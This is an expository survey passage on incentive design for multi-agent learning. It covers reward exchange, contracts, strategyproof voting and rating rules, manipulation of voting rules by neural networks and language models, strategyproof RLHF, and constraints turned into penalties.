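If the same choice comes up every day, the consumers can take turns. This is an equilibrium as long as they give the future enough weight. Never waiting is also an equilibrium, and agents that learn only from their own costs often settle there. Perera and colleagues added a bonus to an agent's reward that it receives only if all of the following are true:

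- the agent's schedule cost it more than the best schedule available to it, given what the others did;
- its cost was nevertheless below its own recent average;
- the population's cost was below average as well.

The agent can work all this out from prices and total demand, without knowing anything about the other consumers' preferences.

Perera and colleagues simulated populations from 1,000 random starting points in a simplified version of the game. When agents gave little weight to the future, most populations learned never to wait without the bonus, but learned to take turns with it. In this version, congestion costs each consumer 1, while taking turns costs 0 one day and 1.5 the next, so the average cost falls by 25%. The same outcomes were stable with and without the bonus, which only changed which of them the populations reached. In a more detailed simulation of two agents with two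 appliances each, the bonus led agents to the better of two equilibria more often.

When only one side used the bonus, both sides still paid less than before, although the side without it sometimes gained more. The learning experiments with the bonus covered only two consumers, while a real grid has far more, with different habits.

### Reward exchange

The owner of an agent may have no wish to give it a conscience. A selfish agent can still agree to share its rewards if the others do the same and everyone ends up with more. In reward exchange, every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, write agent i's reward after the exchange as

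r_i′ = s × r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

In the six-agent game, contributing one more token lowers an agent's own reward by 0.75 and raises the other five agents' rewards by 1.25 in total. After the exchange, the agent bears a share s of its own loss and receives (1 − s)/5 of the others' gain:

change in reward = −0.75 × s + (1 − s)/5 × 1.25 = 0.25 − s

Contributing therefore benefits the agent if s is below 0.25. For a multiplier m and n agents, the same steps give a gain of m/n − s, so the threshold is m/n.

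If each agent keeps 20% of its reward, a lone free-rider ends with 14.5 tokens after the exchange, compared with 15 if it contributes. If each keeps 30%, the free-rider ends with 15.5, so free-riding again earns more than contributing. When all six contribute and keep 20%, each hands over 12 tokens and receives 12 from the others, so none loses anything in the exchange. Each ends with 15 tokens, instead of the 10 it would have had without the agreement.

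The self-interest level, as Willis and colleagues call this threshold, is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation is still in each agent's interest. When the level is high, agents need to exchange only a small part of their rewards. In a social dilemma with n agents, the level can't fall below 1/n, because at that share each agent receives an equal part of the group's total reward, which cooperation always raises.

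In their prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects gains 1, and a player that cooperates gives the other 3. After the exchange, defecting is worth s × 1 and cooperating is worth (1 − s) × 3, so cooperating is better if s is below 0.75. The table lists this and other results. In Chicken, each player wants to hold out while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In Stag Hunt, a player benefits from cooperating only if the other does too. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated self-interest levels for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, which are seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

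| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Lowest possible level (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Chicken | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Public goods game from the example | 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |

Reward exchange can be very demanding in large groups. In the public goods game with 100 agents and a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 0.015, so each agent would have to hand over more than 98% of its reward.

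Sharing rewards more selectively can sometimes reduce how much agents must give away. In one three-player game, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. If players share equally with both others, each must give away 40% of its reward. If each shares only with the player whose choice affects it, 25% is enough, as in the two-player game. Selective sharing doesn't help with a common pool, where every contribution benefits everyone.

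An exchange can also solve part of a dilemma. If the first few tokens contributed to a pool are multiplied by more than later ones, an intermediate s makes it worth contributing the first tokens and keeping the rest.

### Measuring self-interest levels in games played over time

In Commons Harvest and Clean Up nobody can derive the threshold on paper, because agents can cooperate to any degree and have to learn how. Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents at different values of s:

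1. They trained a single agent, then added others one at a time, with no exchange of rewards. In Commons Harvest, this produced agents that quickly ate every apple.
2. Starting from these selfish agents, they lowered s in steps and continued training at each step.
3. They found the value of s with the highest average total reward over five runs, and then used a statistical test (Dunnett's test) to look for a larger s that did no worse.

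They deliberately started from selfish agents because an exchange that can pull agents out of a selfish equilibrium will probably also work from easier starting points.

In Commons Harvest, the average total jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually, from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25. The boundary in Clean Up is less certain, given only five runs at each value and a fairly lenient cut-off for the test. In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

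Exchanging rewards didn't improve the total in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, which had looked like a social dilemma. Even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because doing so makes more of them grow. Agents trained directly in the full group failed to learn this because the reward came too late, and changing their incentives would not have fixed that learning problem.

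When Willis and colleagues trained new agents at the self-interest level, those agents did better than agents with a full team reward. They suggest that a larger personal share makes it easier for an agent to see the effect of its own actions, but that can't be true of every game. In the six-agent example with s = 0.2, contributing 10 tokens raises an agent's reward by 0.5, while random choices by the others make it vary with a standard deviation of about 1. If the agents share the total equally, contributing raises the reward by 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.93, so the effect is easier to detect. Close to the threshold, cooperating raises an agent's reward only slightly, and the agent may take a long time to notice the gain.

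### Formal contracts

Reward exchange applies the same percentage to everything an agent earns. A contract can attach a payment to the particular action that causes the problem. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, add such contracts to a game in four steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which lists who pays whom for each combination of situation and actions. The payments must add up to zero.
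2. Every agent can veto it. After a veto, the agents play the original game.
3. If all accept, the contract takes effect, and it can include a payment for signing.
4. The agents play the game. They remain free to take any action, but the agreed payments are made automatically and change their rewards.

In one prisoner's dilemma, the players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A contract requires a lone defector to transfer 1.5 in reward to the cooperator. Both players then get −1.5, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because they expect −1 with it and −2 without it.

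In the public goods game, a contract could charge 8 tokens to any agent that doesn't contribute and split them among the other five. A lone free-rider would end with 14.5 tokens instead of 22.5, so all six would contribute and nobody would pay the charge. Enforcing the contract requires knowing who contributed, whereas reward exchange requires only a record of what each agent earned.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind lead selfish agents to the highest possible welfare under these conditions:

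- every agent sees the complete state of the game;
- only one agent makes proposals;
- a contract can set any payment for any combination of state and actions, up to the most an agent could earn in the whole game;
- nobody can break a contract after signing it.

The result holds for every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. This requirement rules out empty threats, such as refusing to clean under a contract that makes cleaning profitable. If the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, the contract can depend on states alone, so nobody has to observe the actions.

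The proof works because the proposer can keep the whole gain. It only has to offer the others what they would have received without a contract, so it keeps more when the total is larger. In the public goods game, the proposer could leave the other five with 10 tokens each and keep 40 of the 90. Limiting the size of payments would make the division fairer, but might lower the total. The guarantee no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals.

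Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible outcome for the group. Agents that learned separately did not, and neither did agents that could give one another rewards without committing beforehand.

The larger Cleanup and Harvest games were harder, because early in training an agent can't tell what a contract is worth until the others have learned to respond to it. The researchers therefore spent nine tenths of the training on randomly chosen contracts, and only then let the agents learn which ones to propose and accept. In nearly all the complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group.

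In one of those games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1. No driver would agree to pull back for nothing, but with side payments the ambulance can transfer some of its reward to the cars in exchange for letting it through and still end up better off.

The researchers identified which behaviour to charge for and wrote the form of each contract, leaving the agents to choose one number. In Harvest, for example, the agents learned how much to charge for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

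### Incentives when rewards change

A fixed charge works only while the stakes stay the same. If the six agents had 20 tokens each instead of 10, an agent would gain 15 by holding everything back, and a charge of 8 would no longer deter it. Reward exchange avoids this problem because agents hand over percentages of their rewards, so the self-interest level stays the same if all rewards double.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for agents that reward and penalise one another during training. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues used, a token must be worth at least 1 to secure cooperation. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, it must be worth at least 10, even though the dilemma is otherwise the same. Altmann and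 colleagues point out that rescaling rewards during training, a common technique, keeps the learning stable but leaves the incentive to defect in place.

Their own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average reward and sends back the result. DRIVE then adds the lowest reply to the first agent's reward and, with two agents, subtracts it from the neighbour's.

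Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting and gets 0, while the other keeps cooperating and gets −3. The reply of −3 swaps their payoffs, so the defector ends with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the reply does too.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in four games while rewards grew, shrank, jumped or fluctuated. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three kinds of change and recovered quickly from dips under the fourth. MATE did about as well as DRIVE when rewards were stable, but it got worse under almost every kind of change.

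Inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma even with the original payoffs. The test used a guilt weight of 0.05, which subtracts only 0.15 from the reward of a lone defector that has gained 1. That weight had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, so the right weight depends on the game.

DRIVE needs no such weight, but it assumes that rewards change in the same way for everyone and that agents report them truthfully. A false reply could penalise an agent that had done nothing wrong.

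### Contracts between language models

Language models can negotiate terms in ordinary language, so designers don't have to train them separately for each kind of agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the models played a game only once and had no way to make agreements, they all consistently defected.

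The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, new partners who could see a player's record, contracts with payments, or a mediator. The mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know in advance. The plan could be to cooperate only if everyone has delegated.

All four mechanisms can in theory support cooperation between rational players, but contracts and mediation worked best in practice, and repeated play became much less effective when models faced a variety of partners. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, and this selection for individual payoff increased cooperation under the mechanisms. The models' explanations mostly referred to self-interest, as they should under an approach based on binding transfers.

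The players in those experiments faced small games with known payoffs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave two models a longer task. Each model moves across a board of red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player's starting chips are almost all red, and the other's are almost all blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

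On some boards, one player can finish alone while the other needs help. The models did poorly on these boards because the stronger player had little reason to cooperate. One type of contract let a player promise the other up to 20 of its own points, to be handed over if the player making the promise reached the goal. This gives the stronger player a stake in the weaker one's success, and the weaker player loses nothing by offering the points because it would score zero without help.

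Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts about which squares each player would pay for. In one version, a program carried out the agreed terms. In another, a separate language model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. Contracts the models negotiated themselves could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. However, each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiments don't test whether a shrewder negotiator would get a weaker one to accept terms it should have refused.

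## Changing the rule that combines votes and ratings

Changing agents' rewards requires a designer who sets those rewards, or owners who will sign a contract. A website that collects ratings from other people's programs has neither, but it chooses how to combine the ratings. If it finds a rule under which no agent can gain by misreporting, it doesn't need to know the agents' goals or how they learn, and learning better won't help an agent profit from misreporting. Honest agents benefit too, because they no longer have to predict what the others will report.

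For elections in general, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a voting rule that agents can't manipulate by misreporting their preferences. The case for changing the rule is therefore strongest where one of the theorem's conditions fails, as with ratings on a single scale.

### The mean and the median

Suppose three raters want a product to score 2, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5.33. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4.67, which is closer to the 2 it wants.

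The other two can do the same. If the third rater reports 10 and the second reports 8, the mean is 6. The first rater wants a lower score but can't report less than 0, the third wants a higher one but can't report more than 10, and the second has the score it wants. This is a Nash equilibrium in which all three ratings are false.

The median of the honest ratings is 6, and it stays at 6 when the first rater reports 0. That rater can move the median only by reporting more than 6, which takes it further from their honest rating of 2. The third rater can move it only by reporting less than 6, which takes it further from their honest rating of 8. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone.

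Taking the median rating removes the incentive to exaggerate for any odd number of raters, if the outcomes lie on one scale and preferences are single-peaked. Single-peaked means that each rater has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. With an even number of raters, the designer has to pick one of the two middle ratings, because averaging them would make exaggeration worthwhile again.

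Not all preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the numbers are budgets in millions, and the third voter wants 8 to build a bridge but would rather spend 2 on a ferry than 6 on half a bridge. An honest vote produces a median of 6, the worst of the three budgets for this voter. Voting for 2 instead lowers the median to 2.

The median also doesn't depend on how far away the other raters are. If three raters want 2 and two want 10, the median is 2 and the mean is 5.2. Whether this lowers welfare depends on how the designer measures welfare. In the first example, the three raters' distances from the outcome add up to 6 under the median and 6.67 under the mean, so the median is better. If a rater's loss is the square of the distance, the totals are 20 and 18.67, so the mean is better.

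A strategyproof rule also doesn't guarantee that learning agents will become honest. If all three raters report 9, the median is 9 and no rater can change it alone, so none has an immediate reason to stop reporting 9. Random trials help because an honest report gains an advantage whenever the other two reports fall on opposite sides of it.

### Several qualities at once

The obvious way to extend the median to several qualities is to take the median of each one separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. This can fail when raters care about the final choice and the medians are only an input to it.

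Suppose a program must choose between two answers. Answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 2 for friendliness, while answer B scores 3 and 0. Three raters say how much weight each quality should get, and the program applies the median weights.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on friendliness | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Median | 1 | 1 | A, by 4 points to 3 |

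If rater 1 claims a weight of 3 on accuracy, the median weight on accuracy rises to 3. Answer B now beats answer A by 9 points to 8, and rater 1 gets the answer it prefers.

Exaggerating helps rater 1 because the program has to give up some accuracy to get friendliness. If the program could also offer an answer that scored 3 and 2, that answer would win under any positive weights, and rater 1 would gain nothing by exaggerating.

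### Majority domination under averaging

The Moral Machine project asked millions of people which of two outcomes they preferred in an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car. Other researchers then proposed estimating each person's weights from the answers and using the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this would affect a minority.

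They assumed two groups, with all members of each group agreeing with one another. Doubling every weight leaves a group's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so only the direction of its weights matters. Each group's preferences can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average lies between the arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

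For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results when everyone is honest:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and it gets least when the disagreement is greatest.

Strategic reporting makes this worse because, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that aligns the average exactly with its own true preferences. Suppose the majority's true arrow is (1, 0). In equilibrium, a 30% minority reports (0, 1), the direction that pulls the average furthest, and contributes (0, 0.3). The majority reports about (0.90, −0.43) and contributes (0.63, −0.30). The sum is (0.63, 0), which points where the majority wants, so the minority loses every dispute.

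Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets exactly the outcome it wants whenever there is an equilibrium in which each group sticks to one report. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no such equilibrium exists, and each group would keep changing its report in response to the other. For a 30% minority, this happens when the angle between the two groups' preferences is about 155° or more.

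The proof covers two uniform groups that report their weights directly, but real participants vary and only answer questions about particular cases. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't need to collude if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

The coordinate-wise median removes the incentive to misreport in this model, but it is even worse for the minority. More than half the population reports the majority's weights, so the median for every quality is the majority's weight, and the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A designer could add a minimum-approval requirement to protect the minority, but that limits the permitted outcomes and doesn't change the median.

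### A randomly chosen dictator

Another way to protect the minority is to pick one person at random and apply that person's preferences to everyone. A report matters only if its author is picked, and then it decides everything, so nobody can gain by lying. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average.

The obvious drawback is that if a single draw sets the policy for every car, the majority has a 30% chance of losing every dispute for as long as the policy lasts. Feffer and colleagues note that Gibbard himself found such schemes unattractive because they leave too much to chance. A random dictator will also never choose a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

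Drawing a new person for each decision spreads the risk. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that redrawing has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as a single draw. It also shows that one AI model can reproduce or closely approximate that effect by answering with suitable probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each person. The proofs assume that the value of an answer to each person is a weighted sum of known features.

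Repeated draws still don't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 from option X, while a tenth person would lose 100. A random dictatorship chooses X nine times in ten, so on average the group does worse than if it tossed a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far a random dictatorship can fall short of the best possible welfare.

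They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favour of an option but differed over how much. In the trolley and chatbot data, they also disagreed about whether a consideration counted for or against an option. None of the four sets had a minority with intense preferences facing a nearly indifferent majority, so a designer who expects that pattern should be wary of the method.

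### Which voting rules neural networks can exploit

A rule that isn't strategyproof may still be difficult to exploit. Holliday and colleagues tested eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. In each test, a neural network chose one voter's ballot while everyone else voted honestly. The network's inputs were how much its voter liked each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate. The researchers trained networks of 26 sizes on examples for which they had already worked out the best ballots.

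Minimax and Split Cycle were the two most resistant rules overall. Both compare candidates two at a time. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. These comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in each cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated.

| What the network knew | What it could exploit |
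|---|---|
| Who would win if everyone were honest | Instant runoff, for 30–40% of the gain available with full information; Minimax and Split Cycle hardly or not at all |
| Each candidate's number of first places | With six candidates, only plurality voting and perhaps the Borda count |
| Who wins each two-way comparison | All eight rules, in two of the three models of voters' preferences |
| The margin of each comparison | Little more, except under Borda and Black's rule |

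Black's rule shares Borda's weakness because it uses the Borda count whenever no candidate beats all the others.

The results also depended on how the researchers generated preferences. In the third model, voters and candidates had positions on a plane, and voters preferred nearer candidates. Under this model, even the best networks couldn't profit from manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores.

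Networks also had to be larger to exploit Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, than to exploit Borda. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters allows ties between two candidates. As the number of candidates grew from three to six, a manipulator with full information could gain more, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain.

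Computational difficulty was poor protection against manipulation. Deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected under Nanson's rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently as the number of candidates grows. The networks still learned to manipulate the rule profitably in two of the three models. The elections had at most six candidates, so the worst cases in the theory may never arise.

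### Language models as voters

A language model that can see all the other ballots has an easier problem, because there are only 120 ways to rank five candidates. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark tests this situation in 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether a model's false ballot worked, failed when another would have worked, or was cast when no false ballot could have worked.

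The benchmark also varies the instructions. One version asks the model to vote sincerely, another asks it to get the best winner it can, a third reminds it that honest voting matters, and a fourth gives it the role of an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A random valid ballot improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where a profitable lie exists, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. A model would have to beat these figures to show strategic skill. The baselines measure how many of the possible lies succeed in these elections, not how easily a voter can learn when and how to lie. Borda's lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Holliday and colleagues, who found instant runoff safer than Borda.

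*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested how honestly language models report preferences to systems that match workers to jobs or pupils to schools. The models were truthful much more often than people in comparable experiments. But top trading cycles, which is strategyproof (no participant can gain by lying), didn't always produce more honesty than a system that isn't strategyproof.

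*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that some models bid more truthfully than others in a strategyproof sealed-bid auction. A designer can therefore prove that lying gives agents no advantage and still receive false reports from models that fail to infer this.

### Training a rule against strategic voters

A designer can train a new voting rule on elections that include manipulators, rather than choose an existing rule. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) does this with two neural networks.

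The first network is the voting rule. It represents an election as a graph in which a line connects each voter to each candidate and carries the voter's score for that candidate. From this graph it calculates each candidate's probability of winning. It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, so renaming them can't change the result, and the same network can handle elections of any size.

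The second network plays the strategic voters. It takes a voter's true preferences and produces a ballot designed to get that voter a better result. Training the two together involves these steps:

1. Each voter has a 20% chance of being strategic, and the rest report honestly.
2. The strategy network adjusts its ballots to raise each strategic voter's expected satisfaction, while the voting rule stays fixed.
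3. The voting rule adjusts to raise welfare as measured by the voters' true preferences, given the ballots it actually receives.

The researchers then froze the trained rule and let a new set of strategic voters learn to attack it. For comparison, they did the same with a rule trained only on honest votes. The comparison rule produced significantly lower welfare both when strategic voters knew only their own preferences and when they knew everyone's. In all the tests where voters knew only their own preferences, the new strategic voters did no better than those the first rule had trained against.

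The protection was less reliable when strategic voters knew who would win an honest election. Attackers could then still partly exploit the trained rule.

Training doesn't guarantee that the rule will resist types of manipulation that the strategy network never found. Li and colleagues also didn't fully explore other proportions of strategic voters or study repeated elections, so the rule might do worse in a group where most agents are strategic.

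### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers also combine many people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer the labellers prefer. Labellers who disagree have a reason to misreport their preferences.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that common RLHF methods act much like a Borda count when labellers' preferences differ in ways the methods don't track. Labellers who understand this can steer the result through the labels and comparisons they provide.

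Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the problem into a game:

1. Each of k labellers has a true set of weights for the features of an answer. The value of an answer to a labeller is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights.
2. Each labeller receives n fixed pairs of answers and marks the better one in each.
3. An honest labeller prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the value of an answer to that labeller. Close calls can therefore go either way.
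4. A strategic labeller picks a false set of weights and labels the pairs as if those were its own.
5. The algorithm uses the labels to choose a policy, and each labeller's payoff is the value of that policy under its true weights.

Existing methods aren't strategyproof in this game. Suppose labeller 1 has weights (1, 0) and labeller 2 has weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (½, ½) and answer b has features (¾, 0). If both labellers are honest, a method that maximizes total value chooses a, which is worth ½ to each of them. If labeller 1 labels as though its weights were (1, −1), the estimated total for a drops to ½ and the method chooses b, whose estimated total is ¾. Labeller 1 now gets ¾ instead of ½, labeller 2 gets nothing, and the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

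The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten labellers each put a weight of 1 on the first feature, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. Answer A scores almost 10 on the first feature. Answer B scores only 0.1 on the second feature but almost 10 on a third that nobody cares about. If B's score on the third feature is very slightly higher than A's score on the first, the eleventh labeller can outweigh the other ten by pretending to put a weight of 10 on the third feature. The total value then falls from almost 100 to 0.1, while the eleventh labeller gains only 0.1.

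### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited labels.

Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. All ten also value a compromise answer at 0.99, so its total value is 9.9, compared with about 1 for each favourite.

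Gibbard's results imply that a strategyproof method has to follow a single labeller, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick between such rules at random. Following one labeller means choosing that labeller's favourite, which gets about a tenth of the possible total. A fixed pair helps only if it includes the compromise, and when there are many possible answers, the designer can't know beforehand which one the labellers will all like.

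This is a worst case, and labellers who broadly agree would lose much less. But it means no method can be both strategyproof and close to optimal for every possible set of preferences.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting the problem to cases where the model can raise or lower each feature independently, within fixed bounds. The achievable combinations of average features then form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. This restriction removes the trade-off between accuracy and friendliness that allowed rater 1 to manipulate the coordinate-wise median.

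The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own labels.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median across labellers for every combination of weights in these sets.
4. For each policy, find its lowest value under any of these medians.
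5. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The last two steps make the method pessimistic, since it prefers policies that would still be good if the estimates were wrong.

If the algorithm knew the weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. The best policy raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative, so a labeller cares only about the median's sign. If the median has the sign the labeller wants, lying can't help. If it has the opposite sign, a false report can't change it, just as the rater who wanted a 2 couldn't pull the median below 6.

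Estimates from a limited number of labels can get a sign wrong, which leaves some room for manipulation. With high probability, the gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per labeller, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. The factor κ is larger when a labeller's examples are less informative about the policies that might result. For instance, if the examples never differ in friendliness, the labels can't be used to estimate how much that labeller values it.

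The shortfall in welfare has two parts. One comes from using the median instead of the mean and, according to the proof, is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of labellers. The other comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of labels from each labeller. Doubling the number of labellers therefore requires four times as many labels from each to keep the second part constant.

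The first part deserves some caution because the proof treats the median as approaching the mean as more labellers join. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of +3. The mean is +0.6, so raising the feature would increase total welfare. But the median stays at −1 however many labellers there are, so the algorithm lowers the feature. The majority overrides a minority that cares more, as it did with the self-driving cars.

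The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy. A chatbot often can't be both brief and thorough, and where such trade-offs remain, exaggerating may again be advantageous.

### Other ways to limit manipulation in RLHF

Some methods accept a little manipulation in return for fairer treatment of minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Its method limits how much groups can gain by misreporting in equilibrium, though it isn't strictly strategyproof. The analysis assumes that a group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer, so it doesn't cover a group that lies to promote its second choice.

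Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary RLHF. They prove that it is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however close the call, and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The trained model then has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and following that labeller's choice. Labellers gain nothing by exaggerating, because a label records only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

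This is consistent with the lower bound because the two results concern different decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the method choose one answer from many, so a compromise can beat everyone's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each question as a separate choice between two answers, where a simple vote is already strategyproof. They also assume that the model keeps giving both answers in roughly the proportions the labels imply. If the developer makes the model always give the answer with the higher estimated score, their proof no longer applies.

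## Limiting what agents may do

A designer who has not found a good reward or a rule that resists manipulation may still be able to forbid the harmful behaviour. A constraint limits which actions or policies agents may use, whatever the reward. The 10-token requirement in the public goods game is an example.

Constraints require less of the designer than the other approaches. The difference reward requires a measure of how well the group did, and a strategyproof rule can eliminate most of the group's welfare. To set a constraint, the designer only needs to specify what agents may not do and have a way to detect violations. A constraint that rules out a form of exploitation does so no matter how much agents would have gained from it.

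Constraints can also protect people outside the group. Two sellers that cooperate to keep prices high have resolved a social dilemma between themselves, but their customers pay more as a result. Giving each seller a stake in the other's profits would strengthen their incentive to keep prices high.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

A constrained agent looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

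maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected reward, C(π) is the expected harm and d is the limit on harm. Because the limit applies to expected harm, it allows rare disasters. A policy that causes 100 units of harm once in 100 rounds satisfies a limit of 1.

Most learning methods maximise a single number, so designers often replace the limit with a penalty:

maximise R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

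The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of harm. Since λ × d is the same for every policy, the constraint becomes a form of reward shaping, in which the agent in effect learns from its reward minus λ times the harm it causes.

A penalty weight that is slightly too small can give no protection. Suppose the harm in the public goods game is the number of tokens an agent withholds, and each withheld token gains the agent 0.75. With a weight of 0.7, the agent still gains 0.05 per withheld token, so it withholds all 10, as it would with no penalty. With a weight of 0.8, it loses 0.05 per withheld token, so it contributes all 10.

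If the limit lets each agent withhold 4 tokens, no fixed weight reliably makes an agent withhold that amount. The agent withholds all 10 tokens if the weight is below 0.75 and none if it is above, and it is indifferent at exactly 0.75. Designers can instead adjust the weight during training, raising it when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In this game, the weight would hover around 0.75 while the agent swung between withholding everything and nothing, so only the average amount withheld would be close to 4.

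Blocking forbidden actions avoids having to choose a weight, but a program has to recognise those actions. It can easily reject a ballot with too few names, but it can't detect from a single price whether a seller is colluding.

### A minimum number of approvals

*Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) tested a simpler kind of requirement. The voters were reinforcement learners that elected a committee by approving as many candidates as they liked, in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Each voter's reward was the value it placed on the elected committee.

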